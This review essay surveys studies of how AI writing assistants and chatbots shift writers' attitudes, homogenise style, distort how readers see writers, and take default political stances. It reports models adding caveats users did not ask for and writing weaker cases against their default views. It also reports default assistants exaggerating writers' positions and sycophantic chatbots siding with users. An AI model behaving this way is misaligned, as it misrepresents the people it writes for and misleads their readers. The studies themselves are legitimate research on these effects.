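Warnings can protect political attitudes, at least in conversation with a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Warnings cut the change in attitudes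 by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), and adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

The contrast with DiGiuseppe and Robison's mild message suggests that the kind of bias a warning describes matters. "AI may be biased" describes a flaw in a tool, whereas "AI can be prompted to manipulate you" describes someone's intention, and people seem to resist more when they think someone is trying to influence them. This is only a comparison between studies, which also differed in their topics and models. A direct test would show Orchinik and Rand's warning to people writing with a slanted autocomplete.

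The other paper with an encouraging title is *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. In one experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on those samples from about 30% to 17% while the AI was giving recommendations.

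When the researchers repeated the test, the warning's benefit nearly disappeared. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the critical samples and unwarned participants on 35%, compared with 4% for people who worked without the AI. After the AI was switched off, the rates were 15%, 24% and 6%, respectively. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning protected people, because by then only the unwarned group differed significantly from those who had worked alone. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't significant, and the warned group's error rate was halfway between the other two, so the result is compatible with either some protection or none.

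Warnings had a good chance of working in this task because the correct answer was visible in the picture, so a suspicious participant could look again and count. People writing about the death penalty can check a suggestion only against their own opinion, which the suggestion may be changing.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions, when they might have an effect. A study of flattering chatbots gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less (d = −0.18 for moral trust), but were about as convinced that they were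 right, and about as willing to make amends, as people who saw no banner. The confidence intervals do not rule out reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so a small benefit is possible.

This fits the earlier research that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises, in which disclosure changes how people judge AI content more readily than what they select or share. A later section covers disclaimers for writers who choose between finished texts. Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI for help. That seems a sensible precaution, but the experiments did not test it.

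### How long the shift lasts

Both experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the shift fades or builds up with repeated use. The second experiment had an interval of several weeks before the writing task but no comparable follow-up after it. Naaman told Science News that changing the outcome of an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For autocomplete to do that, the shift would have to last until election day and affect how people vote, and the experiments measured neither.

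## What writers do when suggestions appear

Surveys taken after a writing task don't show what happened during it, so in *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied the writing itself. They gave 19 people in the US and UK an assistant that either praised or criticised social media, and asked for the same kind of post as in the 2023 experiment. Straight afterwards, each writer watched a replay of the session on a video call, which showed every suggestion at the moment it had appeared. The interviewer paused the replay at key points and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning to write. The team also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

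### From a pause to a paragraph

In classical models of writing, the writer reads the question, recalls relevant experiences and facts, and then looks for words. The interviewees began this way too. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another remembered that their wife had lost friends over politics. Then they paused, and about two seconds later a suggestion appeared at the cursor.

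Suggestions that appear when a writer pauses can interrupt their thinking, because people often pause to work out what to say next. One interviewee, a trained writer, said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues call this step attention capture. The interviewee began typing fast to keep the suggestions from appearing.

Next, the writer judges the suggestion, usually by asking whether they agree with it. Suggestions passed this test easily. One person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". People would agree with many more statements about social media than they would think of making, so they accept a lot that they would not have written alone. Polished prose made writers even less critical. One interviewee took the vocabulary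 as a sign of expertise, and two said that after several good suggestions they started pressing tab without reading to the end.

Writers then adapted the text they accepted. One accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, found it too generic, and added personal experience to explain why it was true. Others shortened sentences or swapped words but kept the idea. The finished paragraph could use the writer's own memories and phrasing to support a claim from the model. Two people who disagreed with the assistant wrote rebuttals, so even rejected suggestions could influence what people wrote about.

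Bhat and colleagues call the whole process reactive writing. Nineteen recollections can show that it happens, but not how often. The interview guide also included a question about where the idea for a sentence had come from, and listed the previous suggestion as a possible answer. This may have prompted people to credit the assistant.

In the logs, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one (roughly 250 seconds against 269). Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared during the control group's pauses, and the equivalent time was 72 seconds. They attribute the difference of around 40 seconds to people reading and judging the suggestions, though people could have spent some of it waiting to see what the assistant would offer.

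### Suggested topics in the finished essays

Bhat and colleagues used a language model to sort suggestions and essay text into 20 topics, such as addiction, privacy and global connections, so that they could trace ideas through the logs. When a person had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high as when they had seen none (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 4.23). In the text people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high (1.50 to 1.82).

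If a fifth of writers would mention bullying without seeing a suggestion about it, an odds ratio of 3.97 would raise that share to about half, and a ratio of 1.65 would raise it to 29%. Each additional suggestion on a topic was also associated with 4.4 more words about it, and the writer typed nearly two of them.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete continues what the writer has already typed. Someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying, and would have written about it anyway. Removing accepted text doesn't solve this problem. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

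The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. Writers with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction and loneliness than the control group, and writers with the favourable one gave more to global connections. However, the researchers dropped incomplete logs and sessions of unusual length, which left 462 people in the control group and 423 and 406 in the assisted groups. If each group started with about 500, they excluded about 8% of the unassisted writers and 17% of the assisted ones, so the remaining groups may be less alike than random assignment made them.

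A better test of topic influence fixes the topic of the suggestions in advance. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a home-sharing site. Everyone's assistant ran on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had trained further on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles. One version favoured hobbies, another work and education, and a third hospitality.

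People with the hobby assistant wrote an average of 19.6 words about their interests, compared with 7.3 with the work assistant and 10.2 with the hospitality assistant. The work assistant had a similar effect. Its users wrote 14.3 words about work, compared with about 6 in the other groups. The pattern was weaker for hospitality, perhaps because everyone writing to guests mentions it.

The hobby effect remained when Poddar and colleagues adjusted for the number of words people accepted. They infer that merely displaying a suggestion can influence what people write about. That is plausible, but the adjustment has the same weakness as singling out people who accept nothing. The two researchers who labelled the sentences also knew which assistant each person had used. Neither problem seems likely to explain a difference as large as 19.6 versus 7.3 words, but they leave the size of the indirect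 effect uncertain.

Research on other kinds of writing also points to influence beyond copying. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that assisted answers to analysis and synthesis questions resembled the AI suggestions more than unassisted answers did, in wording, structure and sentiment about particular aspects of the subject. The resemblance was strongest when participants saw a complete answer instead of an outline.

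An assistant can change what a writer discusses without changing their stance. One of Bhat's interviewees already agreed with the assistant that social media is harmful, but said they would probably have given a different reason if they had written alone. A coder who scored only the post's stance would find no effect, even though readers would get a different argument.

### Cultural style without a planted lean

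The assistants in these experiments favoured certain topics or opinions by design. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), however, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha gave GPT-4o only a neutral instruction to complete the text. The participants, 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival. They also wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five of the 118 participants had autocomplete.

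The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 assisted Indian essays and none of the 24 unassisted ones, and the share choosing Christmas was similar (14% with assistance, 12.5% without). The more interesting differences were in how people described the same thing. An unassisted essay on the Hindu festival of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one described family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth".

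To compare whole essays, the researchers converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the lists aligned. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). They also trained a classifier to predict the writer's country. With AI, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% across all tasks, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails, which lacked obvious cultural clues such as biryani or Thanksgiving. Corrections to Indian writers' grammar are unlikely to explain these changes, because the assistant reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

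The essays became more alike, but the evidence on which group moved is weaker. Assisted Indian essays became more similar to unassisted American ones (d = 0.22), while assisted American essays moved less towards unassisted Indian ones (d = 0.12). Chance could account for this gap. The significance tests also made the results look more certain than they are, because they treated each pair of essays as a separate observation even though 53 people wrote all the unassisted essays and each essay appears in many pairs. The first suggestions and the Diwali essays do support the researchers' view that the essays shifted mostly towards American norms.

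Much of this shift could come from suggestions that people accepted, since the assistant supplied 53% of the characters in Indian participants' essays and 42% in Americans'. But the shift still shows that an assistant can change what people express even when nobody has told it to favour anything.

### Why writers felt in control

Bhat's interviewees were confident that they had decided what went into their posts. When asked whether the assistant had influenced their writing, one said no, because they had turned down some of its suggestions. Another could see in the replay that the post had drifted from their neutral starting point, but "was fine with it" because they could have taken any sentence back. Naaman, who also worked on this study, had told Waldron in 2023 that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", but feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

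Writers' feeling of control was partly accurate, since they could reject or edit every sentence. But they could not judge ideas the assistant never offered, or see the points they might have recalled during an uninterrupted pause. Adding personal examples probably strengthened their impression that the argument had been theirs all along.

Writers seem to feel less ownership and control when the AI writes more of the text. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people whose AI assistant produced the main draft of an argumentative essay felt less ownership of it than people who wrote alone or had the AI polish their own text. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies in which longer completions left writers less satisfied and greater AI support reduced their sense of control.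 Inline suggestions are short, so they may influence writers without making them feel that someone else is writing.

Bhat and colleagues recommend showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and moving new ideas to a sidebar. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an editor that makes the AI's influence visible by showing, as people write, how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion. Participants in a small think-aloud study used the display to decide when to rephrase and how much of the AI's answer to keep. This doesn't establish whether the display would protect their attitudes.

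### Three explanations for a change of attitude

Reactive writing describes how ideas get into a text, but it doesn't explain why the writer's own view changes. Williams-Ceci named three possible explanations: cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. All three come from psychology research in the 1950s and 1960s.

The classic evidence for dissonance comes from Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). After a dull task, they offered students either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it had been enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task more favourably than those who got $20. On the dissonance account, $20 was reason enough to lie, but students paid $1 had little excuse and eased their discomfort by deciding that the task had not been so bad. Applied to autocomplete, this account predicts that opinions will shift only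 when people feel that they freely wrote something they did not believe, so writers who already agreed with the assistant should not change their views.

Cognitive dissonance fits the interviews poorly as an explanation, since people mostly accepted sentences they agreed with and reported little unease about it. The theory also did poorly in a large recent test. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. Some wrote against their own view, with either a strong or a weak sense of choice. The theory predicts more attitude change when people feel they chose to write the essay (Sleegers, *When Replication Fails*, 2024), but the experiment found no significant difference. People who wrote against their own view still differed in attitude from people who wrote a neutral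 essay, so writing seems to change minds, but dissonance may not be the reason.

Bem's 1967 paper *Self-Perception: An Alternative Interpretation of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena* explained the same classic result without assuming that the students felt discomfort. An observer would assume that someone who praises a task for $1 liked it, and Bem argued that the students judged themselves in the same way. His account predicts the largest shifts among people with weak initial views. The feeling of control also matters, because people treat a text as evidence of their own opinion only if they think they wrote it freely. Telling them afterwards that the assistant was biased should therefore reduce the shift. The 2026 experiment found no such reduction, which is slight evidence against self-perception, but its groups were too small to rule out a moderate reduction.

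Festinger and Carlsmith recount 1954 experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King in which people who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with moved further towards it than people who only heard the speech. Building on this work, Janis later argued that someone making a case searches memory for points in its favour and neglects the rest, a process called biased scanning. On this account, the shift in opinion depends on which arguments come to mind, regardless of whether the writer or the assistant typed the words. People who reject every suggestion could therefore still move towards the assistant's position, and people who write rebuttals might move away from it.

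Of the three, biased scanning seems to fit the interviews best. One writer said that after a critical suggestion, "I started thinking less about the pros." Biased scanning is also compatible with the finding that a static list of arguments had less effect than autocomplete, because working an argument into an essay takes more thought than reading it. But this evidence doesn't rule out self-perception, because a writer who rejects a suggestion and then makes the same point in their own words has still produced a slanted text from which to infer their opinion.

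An experiment could separate the three by intervening between the essay and the survey. Participants would state their views weeks beforehand, then write the essay with either a slanted assistant or none. A separate coin flip for each of three short steps would decide whether a participant completed it before the final survey. The table shows how each step should affect the shift that the assistant causes.

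| Step before the final survey | If dissonance is the cause | If self-perception is the cause | If biased scanning is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| List arguments against the assistant's side | Little change | Little change | Much smaller shift |
| Read that the screen's flicker can make people tense | Much smaller shift | Little change | Little change |
| See one's own answer from weeks earlier | Same or larger shift | Smaller shift | Little change |

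The note about flicker gives people a harmless explanation for any discomfort, so they have less need to relieve it by changing their opinion. Showing people their earlier answer makes a contradiction more obvious, which should increase dissonance, but that answer is also better evidence of their views than one new essay. But people might just repeat the old answer, which would look like support for self-perception. Listing opposing arguments can change minds by itself, so a comparison group without an assistant would have to go through the same steps.

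If the assistant shifts attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations and a step halves that shift, such an experiment would need about 3,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is only moderately more than the 2,582 people in the two 2026 experiments combined. The same participants can serve for all three steps, and the earlier survey would reduce the number needed somewhat.

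## How AI assistance changes the opinions readers see

Most people who read an AI-assisted text never see the suggestions, the prompt or the writer's first draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), whose study has also circulated as *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, tested what such readers conclude about the writer. The writers in the study used default assistants with no slant added by the researchers: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT in mid-2025.

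### How writers treated the AI's version

The 1,501 writers matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Each gave opinions on three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for everyone eligible. The researchers took the issues from real conversations with chatbots and included equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning propositions.

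For each proposition, writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of the models then received either the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph. A model given the rating or bullet points had to write 100 to 150 words. A model given the paragraph was told to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing its length.

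Writers could edit the AI paragraph, then chose whether they would use that version or their own to explain their opinion to someone. They edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in 21%.

The writers had already written a paragraph themselves, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. In 52% of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did. But the choice had few consequences for them, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people may check AI text more carefully when a misleading paragraph could harm them.

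The researchers did not measure whether the writers' own attitudes changed, so the study can't confirm or contradict the attitude shifts in the autocomplete experiments.

### What readers concluded about the writers

Another 10,017 people each rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis left out cases where writers strictly preferred their own version, because those writers would probably not have used the AI text in real life.

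Readers saw writers who used AI as more extreme in their political opinions (+4.3 on a 100-point scale) and more confident (+7.4). They also found the AI paragraphs more informative, by about 23 points, and clearer and more relevant, by eight or nine. Despite the more extreme opinions, readers saw more hope and optimism in the AI versions, by about nine points each, and slightly less anger and disgust.

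Readers also tended to judge writers who used AI as more educated and as having higher incomes. With AI, the odds that readers placed a writer in a higher category were about five times as high for education and about four times as high for income.

Opinions can appear more extreme without the average moving in either direction. Suppose Hanna rates the plan for the market square 60 but comes across as 65, while a neighbour rates it 40 but comes across as 35. The average opinion on the forum still looks like 50, but the gap between the two has grown from 20 points to 30. A poll of posts that reported only the average would not show the wider gap.

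Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This counts against the innocent explanation that people express themselves badly and the AI reveals how strongly they really feel. Yet the writers believed that the AI version often reflected their opinion better. Perhaps they judged whether they agreed with the paragraph, which is easier than judging what a stranger would infer from it.

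The statistical analysis probably overstates the precision of these results. It accounted for some readers rating higher than others, but not for similarities between ratings of the same paragraph or writer, because the fuller models did not work reliably. With thousands of pairs of paragraphs, this is unlikely to explain away the shifts in extremity or confidence. It matters more for the smallest results, such as a drop of less than one point in how open writers seemed to changing their minds.

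### Less variety, and the role of the writer's input

AI assistance also made the writers seem more alike. The spread of ratings narrowed on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 points in the human paragraphs to 20.5 in the AI ones. (With these spreads, the rise in average confidence corresponds to d of about 0.33.) Although some of the narrowing may occur because ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary, readers still lose some of their ability to tell a hesitant writer from a certain one.

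The three models distorted impressions to almost the same degree, and mostly in the same direction. The writer's input made a bigger difference:

| What the model received | Average size of the shift across 20 attributes |
|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.2 points |
| Bullet points | 9.8 points |
| Full paragraph, to "improve" | 5.9 points |
| Full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.5 points |

Giving the assistant a full draft therefore roughly halved the distortion. That supports the idea that asking AI to revise is safer than asking it to draft, but a shift of five or six points is large for a request that sounds like polishing.

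The increase in extremity was largest when the model received bullet points. A likely reason is that bullet points list a writer's reasons without showing how strongly the writer holds the opinion. Hanna could list the same two advantages of a car-free square whether her support was at 60 or at 95, and nothing in that list would obviously lead a model to write a lukewarm paragraph.

AI models may change the strength of an opinion even when they are told how strong it is. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models, from the older GPT-3.5-turbo to the more recent GPT-5.4. Each model received a position on a five-step scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" and wrote a short argument supporting it. In a fresh session, the same model then had to identify the position from the text. GPT-5.4 correctly identified "agree strongly" more than 99% of the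 time, but "agree" only 15% of the time. In all nine models, moderate positions became strong ones more often than the reverse.

Some of that drift comes from the AI reader. When nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI, their majority verdict never turned "disagree" into "disagree strongly", whereas the model reading the same arguments consistently did. This check covered only one proposition, and an odd one for an AI to argue about, but it is a reason to be careful with studies in which only software judges the texts. Röttger and colleagues used human readers, so their result on extremity doesn't have this weakness. The check also suggests that people who read AI summaries of others' posts may see exaggerated versions of positions that the posts expressed accurately.

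A trial by Abdulhai and colleagues seems to contradict all this. Essays by heavy chatbot users were about 69% more likely to stay neutral on whether money leads to happiness. These users also said the text was less in their own voice. But they had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so these results are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be.

Both results could still be right, because the models had different information. Röttger's models always received the writer's position in some form, while someone who asks a chatbot for an essay may never mention theirs. An assistant might exaggerate an opinion the writer states but produce a balanced essay when the writer states none. An experiment could test this by having the same people request essays with and without stating their view.

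### What writers say they would accept

Röttger and colleagues also asked writers how far they would accept various effects of AI assistance on their writing. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, average acceptance was 81 for seeming clearer and 72 for seeming more relevant, but only 35 for seeming more extreme. About 69% of writers objected to seeming more extreme, while 45% objected to seeming more moderate. They also generally disliked changes to their apparent emotions and demographics.

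Yet most of these writers preferred AI paragraphs that, on average, had the effects they objected to. They may have accepted these effects for the sake of a clearer text, or they may not have noticed them.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations in a second study, with 669 new writers. Three groups saw a pop-up message before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose a version. The first group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant. The second read that it tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, and the third read about all four effects. A control group saw no message.

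The messages did not significantly change how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or strictly preferred them. In the control group, writers edited 23% of the paragraphs and strictly preferred 58%. Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain writers' preference for AI text.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Each group had roughly 150 to 185 writers, who made three choices each. Even if those choices were independent, the study could reliably detect only changes of about nine percentage points or more in preference, or about eight in editing. It could easily have missed the effect of a message that raised the share of paragraphs people edited from 23% to 28%. No readers rated these paragraphs, so it is unknown whether people who edited after a warning made their text more faithful.

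Writers who know that AI tends to exaggerate may still not notice when it exaggerates their own paragraph. They know what they meant, and they probably read their own reservations into a text that barely mentions them. A more informative message would tell Hanna that readers of her own paragraph placed her at 60 and readers of the AI version placed her at 75. If she still chose the AI version, we could fairly say that she had accepted the change. The researchers also tried to reduce the distortion in the model itself, which a later section covers.

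### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues ran two more studies to test whether AI assistance affects what readers do and think. A slightly wrong impression of a stranger might matter little if readers did not act on it.

The first was a trust game with 802 readers. In each of four rounds, readers saw a paragraph and received 20p. They were told they could send any amount of this money to the paragraph's author, who would get three times that amount and could return as much as they liked. Readers therefore had reason to send more if the author seemed likely to be fair. (In reality no author replied, and every reader got back one and a half times what they had sent.) Readers sent 1.56p more, about 8% of the 20p, when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

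In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. For comparison, they also read a paragraph on an unrelated subject such as lighthouses. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's side than human-written ones.

These averages don't describe typical use. Both studies drew on paragraphs that the models had written from bullet points, one of the inputs that produced the largest distortions. From these, the researchers selected the 200 pairs in which the AI and human versions differed most and the 200 in which they differed least, leaving out everything in between. The results were very different for the two sets:

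| | All selected pairs | Least distorted | Most distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money sent to AI-assisted authors | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Extra movement towards the paragraph's side | 1.41 points | No detectable difference | 2.87 points |

Readers in both studies had no reason to suspect AI. Telling them about it might reduce their trust more than it reduces persuasion. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that disclosure can worsen readers' impressions, though less so among people who know more about AI. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages shifted readers' views by nearly ten points on average, with no evidence that an AI label changed the effect.

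### Strong AI text or weak human text

Röttger and colleagues take the larger effects in the most distorted pairs as a sign that the change in perception itself drives trust and persuasion. But they did not randomly assign paragraphs to high or low distortion. Distortion is the difference between two texts, so it can be large because the AI version is unusual or because the human version is. A thin, vague human-written paragraph leaves the AI a lot to change, and it probably would not have persuaded many people in the first place.

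The paper gives the differences in persuasion between AI and human text, but not the average for each of the four kinds of paragraph. Very different averages could produce the same differences. In the invented examples below, each number is how far a paragraph shifts its readers' opinions.

| | AI, most distorted | Human, most distorted | AI, least distorted | Human, least distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
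| If only the AI text varies | 6.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| If only the human text varies | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In both rows, AI text has an advantage of 2.9 points in the most distorted pairs and none in the others. The advantage in the first row arises because distortion makes AI text more persuasive than a decent human paragraph, whereas in the second the AI only brings poor paragraphs up to the usual standard.

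Ratings varied more for human paragraphs than for AI ones, so human text should account for more of the variation in the gap between the two. For confidence, squaring the standard deviations gives variances of about 581 for human text and 420 for AI text. If the two varied independently, human text would account for 581/(581 + 420), or 58%, of the variation in the gap. If persuasiveness follows the same pattern, weak human text explains somewhat more than half of the 2.87 points. This is a rough guess because it relies on confidence alone, and persuasiveness may behave differently.

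The researchers measured distortion by averaging the size of the change across 20 attributes, including clarity, relevance and informativeness. Since informativeness moved by about 23 points and extremity by 4.3, many of the "most distorted" pairs must be ones where the AI mainly made the paragraph more informative. If those paragraphs persuaded more people, that would be unsurprising and wouldn't show that exaggerating someone's position is persuasive.

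Some of the "weak" human paragraphs, however, may have accurately described mixed feelings. The study scored persuasion as movement towards whichever side the paragraph took. A writer who sees both sides gives readers little reason to move either way, so the paragraph scores close to zero. If the AI turns it into a clear case for one side, readers move more, but that advantage comes from misrepresenting the writer.

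In a different kind of persuasion, text conversation, AI's lead does shrink against more skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which an AI or a human tried to persuade people about UK policy or a charitable donation. On policy attitudes, the AI beat randomly recruited online workers by 8.2 points. It beat elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, by 4.6.

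The rest of the AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of text. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since trained against it (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Röttger's paragraphs were also short, which makes it less likely that the AI versions would have beaten skilled human writing. But the debates were conversations with an AI told to persuade, so they can't establish how AI-assisted paragraphs affect readers.

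To test directly whether exaggeration makes AI text more persuasive, the researchers could generate several AI versions of the same human-written paragraph and pick one that readers find faithful and one that exaggerates the writer's position. They would make sure that both are equally clear and informative, then randomly assign readers to them. Any difference in persuasion would then come from the exaggeration. Adding a version by a skilled human editor would show how much of the AI text's overall advantage comes from ordinary good editing.

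Even if weak human text explains most of the advantage, AI assistance could still affect public debate. Most people aren't elite debaters, so the human-written paragraphs in the study are probably closer to the writing that assistants replace than an elite debater's would be. Readers would then find arguments from poor writers more convincing than before, which could be fairer to people who write badly but have good reasons, though it would also help people with bad reasons.

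### Petitions written with AI

If assistants mostly help weak writers, the benefit should show up where people need to persuade others. The petition site Change.org made a tool that drafts petitions from a short description fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries and in Australia during those weeks in late 2023.

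The researchers estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions whose writers had access to the tool. The typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and petitions became more similar to one another. Independent raters found petitions from writers with access to the tool much better written (d = 0.96) and much more persuasive (d = 0.86).

Petitions did not do better as a result. The share that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to 1.3. That is compatible with no change, or with an improvement that is small relative to the roughly 35% of petitions that ever got a comment. The share reaching ten signatures did not rise either.

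Writers whose first petition received no comments did no better with their second if they had access to the AI tool by then. If the tool mainly helps weak writers, this group should have gained the most. This comparison is less rigorous than the one between countries, because people decide whether and when to write again.

Corpus and colleagues suggest several reasons. The AI may have improved the wording without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing, or readers may have suspected that AI was used. Writers may also have felt less attached to a petition they hadn't written and shared it with fewer people. People may also have time to sign only a few petitions, in which case making all of them more persuasive won't produce more signatures overall.

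The persuasion result could still be right. Röttger's readers were paid to read every paragraph to the end, whereas a petition can persuade only the people who find it and choose to read it.

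## The stances that models write when drafting and revising

The writers in the UK study told the AI what they thought before it wrote anything. Many users only name a subject, which leaves the model to pick a side or avoid taking one. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) measured what ten default models do in that situation.

### Turning real requests into a test

The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They used software and human checks to find the messages about politics, grouped similar ones, and identified 212 issues, ranging from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing.

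The templates come from about 8,700 messages in which people asked for help with writing. Annotators took out the issue and any words that favoured a side, but kept everything else, including the spelling mistakes. For example, one user's request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever issue the researchers insert. The annotators produced 3,916 different templates, so the full set contains 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 requests.

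On marijuana, for example, the neutral request asks for a poem about "the legalization of marijuana", while a second request adds that this is a good idea and a third that it is a bad idea. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labels the poem from 1 (only in favour) to 5 (only against). A 2 means the poem strongly favours legalisation but mentions a drawback, and a 3 means it is neutral or ambivalent. Refusals get their own label.

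A single poem is weak evidence of a model's stance, because the type of text also affects how one-sided it is. A manifesto will be more one-sided than a report whoever writes it. The researchers therefore repeated each request with a sample of 1,000 templates. They counted a label as the model's default stance on an issue if at least half of the texts on that issue had it. They also compared the classifier's labels with human ones. The classifier almost never confused "for" with "against", but it did mix up "only" and "mostly", so the results are more reliable for the direction of a stance than for its strength.

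### Default stances on 212 issues

The ten models were two versions of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 2.5, two of OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 mini and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers tested most of them in November 2024, and Grok and DeepSeek in July 2025. They did not test Claude or Gemini.

Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212. It was neutral on 69, in favour on 67 and against on 44. Some of these stances are appropriate, since 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, and few people want a balanced essay on domestic violence. Those 25 issues could account for more than half of the 44 that GPT-4o-mini wrote against.

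The model still takes one side on many issues that people disagree about. GPT-4o-mini nearly always stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions. No obvious principle would make abortion contested and gender-inclusive language settled, at least in the United States.

The models usually followed instructions to take a side. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly favourable texts on 79% of the issues when the request was positive, and mainly critical ones on 93% when it was negative. But it often added unrequested caveats. Its typical text mentioned a disadvantage on 77 of the positively framed issues and an advantage on 86 of the negatively framed ones.

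On issues where the models more often wrote entirely favourable texts unprompted, they also tended to write entirely critical ones less often when asked (a correlation of −0.58). Someone who disagrees with the model's default stance may therefore get a weaker version of their case than someone who agrees with it.

### How similar the models are

Röttger and colleagues compared pairs of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. It is 0 when the two models' label percentages are identical and 1 when the models have no labels in common. Averaged over the issues, it was below 0.03 for every pair, which the researchers describe as an extremely high degree of similarity.

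The divergence between two models is about 0.03 if one favours a policy in 50% of its texts and the other in 70%. Switching between the least similar models could therefore noticeably change the chance of getting a favourable text. Models in the same family, such as the two Llamas, were closer, with values below 0.01. The largest differences concerned China. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek often wrote positively about China's political system and almost never negatively, while the other models were more critical.

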